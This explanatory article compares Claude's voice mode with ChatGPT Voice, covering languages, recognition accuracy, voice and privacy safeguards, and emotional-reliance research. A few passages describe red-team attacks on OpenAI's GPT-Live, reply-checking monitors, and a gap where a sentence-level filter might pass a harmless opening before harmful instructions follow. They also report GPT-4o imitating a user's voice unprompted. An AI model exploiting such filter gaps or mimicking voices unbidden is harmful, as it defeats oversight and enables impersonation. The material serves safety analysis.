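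The claim was already doubtful on computers. OpenAI brought its new voice feature to the ChatGPT desktop app on July 23, the same day as the Claude upgrade. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT desktop app with GPT Voice for talking through work* reported that the feature worked with plugins and local files and could operate programs on the computer. Android Authority's *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks* (2026) confirms the date and lists only paid plans. A subscriber with an email plugin could probably have drafted a message by voice that day, though neither article describes anyone trying it.

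OpenAI added plugins to its live voice feature on the web, iPhones and Android phones on September 23. Free users got the plugins their plan supports. Claude's clear lead over ChatGPT on phones therefore lasted two months. The table compares the two products in late 2026, according to the companies' own pages.

| | Claude's voice mode | ChatGPT Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Connected apps on phones and the web | Since July 23 | Since September 23 |
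| Free plan | One app | Plugins that the plan supports |
| Default permission | Claude asks before each action | Low-risk actions run without a request |
| Way to approve during a voice conversation | Not published | On screen |
| Longer tasks | In any conversation in the merged app | In ChatGPT Work, where an unfinished task can continue in text after the call |

Google was working on the same thing. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* cites an August 2026 Google post about new productivity features in Gemini Live. Claude did better than ChatGPT in Android Authority's reminder test in July, but ChatGPT Voice can now use plugins on phones, so the test doesn't show how the two compare today.

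## Languages and switching between them

In the July post, Anthropic listed eleven language options for voice mode: English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Brazilian Portuguese, Latin American Spanish and European Spanish. These cover ten languages, because Spanish appears twice. eWeek counted the options and put "11 Languages" in its headline.

### Why other counts were higher

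Reports of the June rollout gave the number of languages as 19, which is English plus the 18 that TestingCatalog had found in the app in May. The site warned that the list could change before release. In June, an Android Authority reporter's iPhone offered Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian, none of which is on the July list.

*How to use Claude's voice mode* (Bonifacic, 2026), an August guide in Engadget, lists 14 languages. It adds Chinese, Cantonese, Russian, Turkish and Ukrainian to the July languages but leaves out Indonesian. Apart from Chinese and Cantonese, its languages are the twelve in Anthropic's *Use dictation on Claude Mobile*, so the count may come from the separate dictation menu.

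The July list may be incomplete, since Anthropic introduced it with "Available languages include". Its eleven options match the display options for Claude's menus and buttons. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Your Preferred Language* already listed these in 2025, when voice mode worked only in English. Someone may have copied the display languages into the announcement and missed others that voice mode supported, or Anthropic may have withdrawn Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian between June and July.

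Anthropic promises "many more languages" on its November 9 help page but doesn't name them. The only current list is the menu in the app.

### Switching by hand

Voice mode starts in English. Users can change the language by asking Claude aloud or by choosing one in the voice settings, which are under Capabilities in some versions of the app and under General in others. The app's display language has no effect on voice mode, so someone who uses the app in Korean still has to set voice mode to Korean.

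Text chat has no such rule. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* says that Claude will answer in whatever language the user writes, regardless of the display setting, so the language model can evidently recognize a language from text. In voice mode, however, the speech recognizer probably has to be set to the right language before the model receives any text, and the app needs a suitable voice for the reply. If so, choosing Opus instead of Haiku won't help Claude detect a change of language.

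A spoken request to switch probably works best in the language voice mode is already using. A user can say "Let's speak Italian" in English, and would then ask in Italian to return to English. Someone who speaks no English needs the settings menu the first time. Anthropic doesn't say whether a language requested aloud carries over to the next conversation.

The July post invites users to talk in the language they think in, "switching mid-conversation". Engadget pointed out that users have to announce each change, although the post's wording could suggest that Claude switches automatically. Anthropic repeated in its summer guide that Claude doesn't detect the language. In November it described the same two ways to switch and didn't mention detection.

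### Why automatic detection is hard

To show words as the user speaks, as Claude does on the web and desktop, the recognizer has to choose a language almost from the first syllable. Waiting for more speech can't always help, because some turns are only one word long, and "no" is the same word in English, Spanish and Italian.

Related languages are easy to confuse. Spanish and Portuguese share much of their vocabulary, and everyday Hindi sounds very similar to Urdu. Accents could also mislead a detector that relies on sound. For example, a Brazilian may speak English with the vowels and rhythm of Portuguese.

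Even a good detector would make mistakes that a manual setting avoids. If it identified the language correctly in 98% of turns, someone who spoke only German would still get a transcript in the wrong language about once in 50 turns. The developer could make the detector require strong evidence before changing languages, but it would then be slower to detect a real switch. Manual switching suits people who stay in one language but is a nuisance for bilingual families.

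### When the setting doesn't match the speech

The dictation feature in Claude Code also defaults to English, and Anthropic's *Voice dictation* describes what can happen when the language setting doesn't match the language spoken. The transcript can come out garbled or in the wrong language, and a mismatch is also worth checking for when the recognizer finds no words. Voice mode may use a different recognizer, but any recognizer set to English looks for English words, so it might turn the Spanish "¿Qué hora es?" ("What time is it?") into something like "Kay or as". Claude may be able to guess what a short phrase like that meant, but probably not a long sentence.

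*BuzzASR* (2026) reports that a recognizer from the company Cohere had a character error rate of 5.79% in French, 67.96% in Indonesian and 102.72% in Hindi. The Indonesian and Hindi rates are probably so high because Cohere hadn't built the recognizer for those languages. The rate can exceed 100% because a recognizer can add characters that don't belong in the transcript.

### How accurately recognizers hear each language

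Researchers usually measure accuracy with the word error rate:

**word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken**

Suppose a user says the ten words "Please move my dentist appointment from Tuesday to Thursday afternoon", and the recognizer writes "Move the dentist appointment from Tuesday to Thursday after noon." It has dropped "please", replaced "my" with "the", and split "afternoon" in two, which counts as one wrong word and one added word. These four errors give an error rate of 40%, although Claude would still move the appointment correctly. If the recognizer had only replaced "Thursday" with "Saturday", the error rate would be 10%, but Claude would move the appointment to the wrong day.

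*FireRedAudio* (2026) compared three audio models on FLEURS, a collection of sentences that people read aloud. The table shows the models' error rates for the non-English languages on Anthropic's July list.

| Language | FireRedAudio | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.66% | 1.07% | 1.61% |
| Spanish | 2.00% | 1.77% | 2.48% |
| Indonesian | 2.49% | 2.06% | 3.17% |
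| German | 3.00% | 2.25% | 3.23% |
| Portuguese | 3.02% | 2.28% | 3.19% |
| French | 3.44% | 2.23% | 3.53% |
| Hindi | 6.80% | 8.06% | 10.53% |
| Japanese (characters) | 3.21% | 2.14% | 3.13% |
| Korean (characters) | 4.87% | 3.74% | 4.33% |

Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so researchers count wrong characters instead of wrong words. *FireRedAudio* did the same for Korean, so the Japanese and Korean rows aren't comparable with the others. Among the remaining languages, all three models made the most errors in Hindi, three to five times as many as in Spanish.

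Reading aloud is easier to transcribe than ordinary speech. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compared four recognizers on eight Hindi datasets and found average error rates between 13.8% and 14.5%, or about one word in seven. In recordings about farming, *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) found an error rate of 16.2% for the best Hindi recognizer, Google Speech-to-Text, and 30.0% for Google's Chirp 3.

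The choice of test affects measured accuracy in other languages too. In the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the same recognizer had an average error rate of 3.85% on nine languages in FLEURS and 15.09% on seven Asian languages in GigaSpeechBench, a harder test. The two groups of languages differ, so the test doesn't explain the whole gap.

Accuracy also falls sharply outside the major languages. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives an average error rate of 2.81% for 14 major languages and 31.89% for a group of 64. The 14 include Chinese, Russian and every language on Anthropic's July list except Indonesian. Poor recognition is therefore unlikely to be why Anthropic left Chinese and Russian off the list, but it would be a good reason not to offer dozens of smaller languages.

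Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for voice mode in any language, so these figures are only a guide to which languages are likely to cause trouble.

### Two languages in one sentence

Bilingual people often change languages in the middle of a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A Hindi speaker might say "Meeting ko Friday pe shift kar do" ("Move the meeting to Friday"), with three English words in a Hindi sentence. A single language setting can't fully match such speech, whether the user or a detector chooses it.

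*Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) tested speech recognizers on Hindi recordings in which annotators had marked the English words. It accepted English words written in either Latin or Hindi script. Chirp 3 replaced 10.2% of the Hindi words and 12.8% of the English words with wrong ones. Shrutam-HindiASR-1.0, a recognizer made for Hindi, did so with 12.8% of the Hindi words and 28.3% of the English words.

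In the meeting example, most of the request's meaning is in the three English words. If errors were independent, Shrutam would get at least one of them wrong 63% of the time, compared with 34% for Chirp 3. A recognizer that works well in both languages can therefore handle a few borrowed words, while a specialist in one language may miss the important part of the request.

*CoSE-E* (2026) compared mixed and single-language speech from business settings. Mixing significantly increased errors in 39 of 62 comparisons. The strongest systems, AssemblyAI, Scribe and Gemini, made roughly two to five more errors per 100 words on mixed speech. OpenAI's Whisper, which had to detect the language itself, settled on one language and translated the rest into English. Its transcript could look fluent, so a user might not notice the error.

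An overall error rate can hide how poorly a system recognizes one of the languages in mixed speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested 11 systems on speech that mixed English with Yoruba, a West African language. Systems with lower overall rates usually made fewer errors on English words (a correlation of 0.74), but the overall rate had almost no relation to errors on Yoruba words (−0.10).

Researchers have studied some language combinations much more than others. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a review, counted 15 papers on Hindi mixed with English, seven on Japanese with English, and two or three each for French, Italian, Portuguese and Indonesian.

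This matters for language practice, which Anthropic recommends as a use of voice mode. A learner who interrupts a Spanish conversation to ask, "How do I say 'deadline'?" is mixing languages in this way. Typing the English word is safer than saying it. Claude also may not judge pronunciation reliably, because it probably receives only a transcript.

### Reasoning and speaking in another language

Recognizing a language, reasoning in it and speaking it with a native accent are separate abilities, and Anthropic has published results only for reasoning. Its *Multilingual support* reports scores on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages. Each figure below is a percentage of the same model's score in English.

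| Language | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 99.2% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| French | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Italian | 99.2% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| German | 99.1% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Japanese | 99.2% | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| Indonesian | 99.1% | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Korean | 99.1% | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| Hindi | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |

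The differences between languages are small. If Haiku answered 85 of 100 questions correctly in English, it would answer about 82 in Hindi. The smallest model used to have larger gaps. In Anthropic's October 2025 version of the table, Haiku 3.5 scored 89.1% as high in Korean as in English, and 91.2% as high in Indonesian. For Hindi speakers, speech recognition is now probably a bigger problem than reasoning. However, Anthropic tested the models on written questions at maximum effort, so the gaps could be wider in voice mode.

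Exam scores also don't measure how Claude treats the user. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's research from July found that Claude tends to be warm and reassuring in Hindi but challenges assumptions more in English. In Indonesian, it tends to carry out a request without mentioning its uncertainty. Someone who rehearses a pitch in Hindi may therefore need to ask for blunt criticism.

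The accent depends on the speech synthesizer, not on Opus or Haiku. Having two Spanish options is useful because speakers in Madrid and Mexico City pronounce words like "gracias" differently. Anthropic lists only Brazilian Portuguese, so a user in Lisbon can expect a Brazilian accent. In May, TestingCatalog wrote that the speech still had the cadence of text to speech. Anthropic hasn't published a test of how native the voices sound, but a native speaker can get a quick impression by asking Claude to read out local street names, prices and dates.

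## Voices, recordings and emotional reliance

On its voice help page, Anthropic lists three safeguards: a small set of preset voices, a design that avoids imitating particular people, and the same usage policy as in text chat. The first two address impersonation. The usage policy covers harmful requests of any kind, such as a request for a scam script.

### Preset voices and impersonation

Claude's users can only choose a voice from the list and adjust its pace. They can't upload a recording for Claude to copy. If they could, someone could make Claude speak in a company director's voice, phone an employee and ask for a bank transfer.

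A voice model can also copy someone without being asked. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024) reported that OpenAI's voice assistant had imitated a user's voice during testing. GPT-4o was a single model that both took in and produced audio, so the user's voice could influence the sound of the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* calls this kind of imitation "unauthorized voice generation". OpenAI also tested for speaker identification, in which a model recognizes who is talking.

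Claude is much less exposed to both risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model "outputs text only". Anthropic said the earlier Opus 4.7 accepted voice dictation as text and produced audio "via text-to-speech". A model that reads a transcript can't recognize a voice, and a synthesizer working from written words has no recording of the user to imitate. These descriptions are also the best evidence so far that voice mode is a cascaded system.

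Anthropic adds that Claude writes original responses and doesn't mimic "specific speech patterns". This is a weaker safeguard, because language models can easily write in someone's style. A user who asks Claude to play a blunt client will presumably hear blunt replies, though still in a preset voice.

Even with preset voices, someone could record Claude's reply and play it to a victim as the voice of a bank employee. On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that supported audio from ChatGPT Voice now carried SynthID, a watermark that software can detect, and that people could check audio files with a public tool. Anthropic doesn't list a watermark among its safeguards.

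Anthropic says its usual misuse detection systems also monitor voice conversations. In a cascade, these systems can process the transcript like a typed chat, so they should catch a spoken request for a phishing email about as well as a typed one if the speech recognizer transcribes it correctly.

### What happens to transcripts and audio

Claude's app saves a transcript of each voice conversation, and the user can delete it like any other chat. Anthropic says it removes a deleted conversation from the chat history immediately and from its back-end storage within 30 days. If a consumer lets Anthropic use chats to improve Claude, the company may keep the data for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify the consumer. The five-year period applies only to new or resumed chats.

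Anthropic is much less clear about the audio. Its *What personal data is collected when using dictation* says that the company deletes a dictation recording after converting it to text and doesn't train its models on the user's voice. A separate page for business customers, *What Personal data is collected when using dictation*, contains the same two commitments. Neither page mentions voice mode, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an equivalent page for it.

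| | Dictation | Voice mode |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the user | Deleted after conversion to text | Not published |
| Training on the user's voice | No | Not published |
| Text of the conversation | Saved with the chat | Saved with the chat |
| Training on consumers' text | If the user allows it | Presumably the same |

Users can't assume that Anthropic treats the two features alike, though it may, since both turn speech into text. Other companies have chosen different rules for voice data. According to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation FAQ*, audio clips stay with a chat until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes them within 30 days, with some exceptions. OpenAI may train on dictation audio if a consumer has chosen to share it. Mistral AI may train on recordings from its Free, Pro and Student plans unless the user opts out, according to its page *Do you use my voice messages to train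 your models?*

A user who doesn't want Anthropic to keep a recording is therefore better off with dictation, because the company has promised to delete dictation recordings. The text stays in the chat either way.

Outside companies may also handle the data. ElevenLabs, which supplies text to speech for Claude for Work, needs the words of Claude's reply but not the user's voice. Those words can be sensitive too, for example if an employee asks Claude to read out a letter about someone's salary. According to the July 2026 supplier list copied by ConductAtlas, ElevenLabs processes data in the United States, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft provide cloud infrastructure for all Anthropic products. The list doesn't show which company, if any, receives the microphone audio.

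Anthropic accepts some obligations for spoken health information. US health privacy law requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with a company that handles patient data on its behalf. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* lists "Voice" among the Claude Enterprise features the agreement covers. The entry could mean voice mode, dictation or both, so a hospital should ask Anthropic which is covered before letting doctors discuss patients aloud with Claude.

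### Other people in the room

In hands-free mode, the microphone can pick up anyone nearby. Suppose a user asks Claude for a recipe while a visitor mentions a medical diagnosis. The recognizer may add the visitor's words to the user's question, and the app then saves them in the transcript. If the user has allowed training on chats, those words could become training data, even though the visitor never saw the setting.

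This can also happen after the user has finished with Claude. On the web and desktop, voice mode stays on until the user clicks "Stop". Someone who forgets and talks to a colleague may later find part of that conversation in the chat history.

Push-to-talk better protects other people's privacy because the app doesn't need to listen between questions. Headphones help keep visitors from overhearing Claude read out the user's email.

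The help page doesn't cover bystanders' privacy. In some places, recording a private conversation requires everyone's consent, and a user may not know whether briefly processing a visitor's speech counts as recording. The user can avoid the problem by telling visitors that Claude is listening or by ending voice mode when they arrive.

### Voice mode at work

An Enterprise owner who wants to turn off voice mode for the whole organization has to contact Anthropic's support team. The help page doesn't describe a switch that owners can use themselves, or any way for owners on the smaller Team plan to disable the feature. A company on the Team plan could still forbid employees to use voice mode, but would have to rely on them to comply.

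An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* requires business customers to tell users that the organization can access and control the data they submit. If an employee talks to Claude about a dispute with a manager, the transcript may therefore not be private. The customer is also responsible for any user consents and notices that the law requires. The clause covers people who use the account and doesn't mention clients whose speech the microphone picks up.

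Voice mode is also still in beta. Under the same terms, Anthropic provides beta features "as-is" and limits its liability for them to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is less. A company that pays $50,000 a year could therefore recover at most $1,000 for a loss caused by a fault in voice mode.

### Whether talking increases emotional reliance

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that can harm a person's well-being or relationships. Speech might encourage this because it feels more like talking to a person than typing does, and users seem to discuss their feelings more when they speak.

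For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024 to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey". Most classifiers detected their cue 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text conversations.

The cues were slightly more common in ChatGPT's older Standard Voice Mode, a cascaded system, than in the speech-to-speech Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have been used to the newer mode. Even so, the result shows that people can have emotional conversations with a system that receives only a transcript of their speech. Claude's voice mode probably also works from a transcript, and that design would not protect users from emotional reliance.

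These numbers don't show that speaking made anyone more emotional, because users chose whether to speak or type, and people who want comfort may prefer to speak. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people to speak or type.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

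In the revised version of the paper, from October 2025, neither voice had a significant effect on these outcomes compared with text. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whether they were assigned text or voice. The original version, from March, reported that voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use.

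Phang and colleagues likewise associate voice with better well-being after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT. But that adjustment removes the effect of extra use, so it would hide harm if an engaging voice made people talk for longer and the extra time made them lonelier. The lack of a significant difference between the randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence about the effect of voice.

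The trial can't rule out a small effect, or a large one in a few people. Participants had 31,857 conversations, a little more than one per person per day, so the average result is weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every evening. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't compare chatbot users with non-users. Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes but may not have caused them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

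A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users, of whom 1,743 were especially heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode. The heavy users were slightly more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend, though most didn't. They were also slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Claude's automatic model upgrades could also distress daily users, who might find that its manner has changed overnight although the voice is the same.

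Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a study of emotional reliance in voice mode, but it did report that voice sessions got longer after hands-free conversation arrived. The trial suggests looking at the users with the longest sessions, since a problem among them could easily be missed in an average over all users.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-Live

OpenAI published safety results for GPT-Live in its system card on July 8, 2026. One set of tests used real recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The other used difficult prompts that OpenAI wrote and turned into synthetic speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) on the topics that both sets covered. Higher scores are safer, and the maximum is 1.

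| Topic | Real: AVM | Real: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: AVM | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The scores don't show how often GPT-Live gives a harmful answer in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose hard cases. It built the real-recording tests around situations where the older models had not responded well. This favors the new model, which would probably score somewhat better even if both systems were equally safe overall.

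That advantage makes the result for emotional reliance more worrying. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on real recordings, lower than its predecessor's 0.88. OpenAI says the difference isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't give the number of recordings, so readers can't tell how large a decline the test could have missed. GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.78, the same as the older mini model.

In tests with synthetic speech, both new models improved clearly on emotional reliance. OpenAI notes that real cases often have longer histories, less obvious risks and users who keep pushing the model toward unsafe answers. Reliance usually develops over many conversations, so a model can handle a single prompt well and still encourage reliance over several months. OpenAI said at launch that it would monitor emotional reliance over the longer term.

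The tests with real recordings may also not show how well the model handles spoken input. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated the response, but it doesn't make clear whether GPT-Live received the recording or the transcript. For the synthetic tests, OpenAI states that the input was audio.

OpenAI also had internal and external testers attack the model with its outside safeguards turned off. Their methods included childlike voices, impersonation, scams and distorted audio. Early rounds led OpenAI to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model already handled voice cloning and impersonation in line with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed that its fixes worked, but it gives no success rates for the attacks.

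In the finished product, separate systems check the user's speech and GPT-Live's replies during the conversation. They can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the call.

If Claude's voice mode is a cascade, Anthropic could check each written sentence before the user hears it. But a filter might approve a harmless opening sentence before the model writes the dangerous instructions that follow. Anthropic hasn't said whether voice mode checks replies this way or what it does when a user sounds suicidal.

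### What Anthropic's text tests could miss

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a separate safety test of voice mode in 2026. It publishes a system card with each new model, but the July upgrade added existing models to voice mode. The system card for Opus 5, published the day after the upgrade, lists no section on voice or audio in its several-page table of contents.

Much of that card still applies to spoken conversations. Anthropic tested how Opus 5 responds to harmful requests, people at risk of suicide or self-harm, and people with eating disorders, including in multi-turn conversations. If voice mode passes a transcript to the same model, these results are a reasonable starting point for assessing it, but the card's table of contents has no section on emotional reliance.

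Text tests give Claude the user's exact words, but voice mode has to transcribe them from speech and can make mistakes. If a user says "I can't do this anymore" and the recognizer writes "I can do this anymore", Claude may miss a warning sign. Even with a correct transcript, Claude may not notice that someone who says "I'm fine" is crying, or that the speaker is a child using a parent's phone.

Even a well-written reply from Claude can fail when spoken. A cheerful synthetic voice may sound callous when it reads advice about self-harm, and a user who interrupts may never hear the warning at the end. A helpline number heard once is harder to use than one the user can tap on a screen. Anthropic found that Opus 5's answers in some harm-reduction conversations were longer and more detailed than they should have been. Length is a bigger problem in speech because a listener can't skim.

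Voice mode may also use different instructions and settings from those in Anthropic's safety tests. In those tests, Claude handled harmful requests better when the system prompt, the text that tells it how to behave in the app, included safety instructions. Anthropic hasn't said whether voice mode uses the same instructions, or whether the model reasons as long before speaking as it did in the tests.

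Anthropic could check much of this by turning its existing written prompts into speech, as OpenAI did, and playing them to the finished app. Testers would need to judge the audio that users hear as well as the transcript, since the transcript wouldn't show that the tone was callous or that a warning never played.
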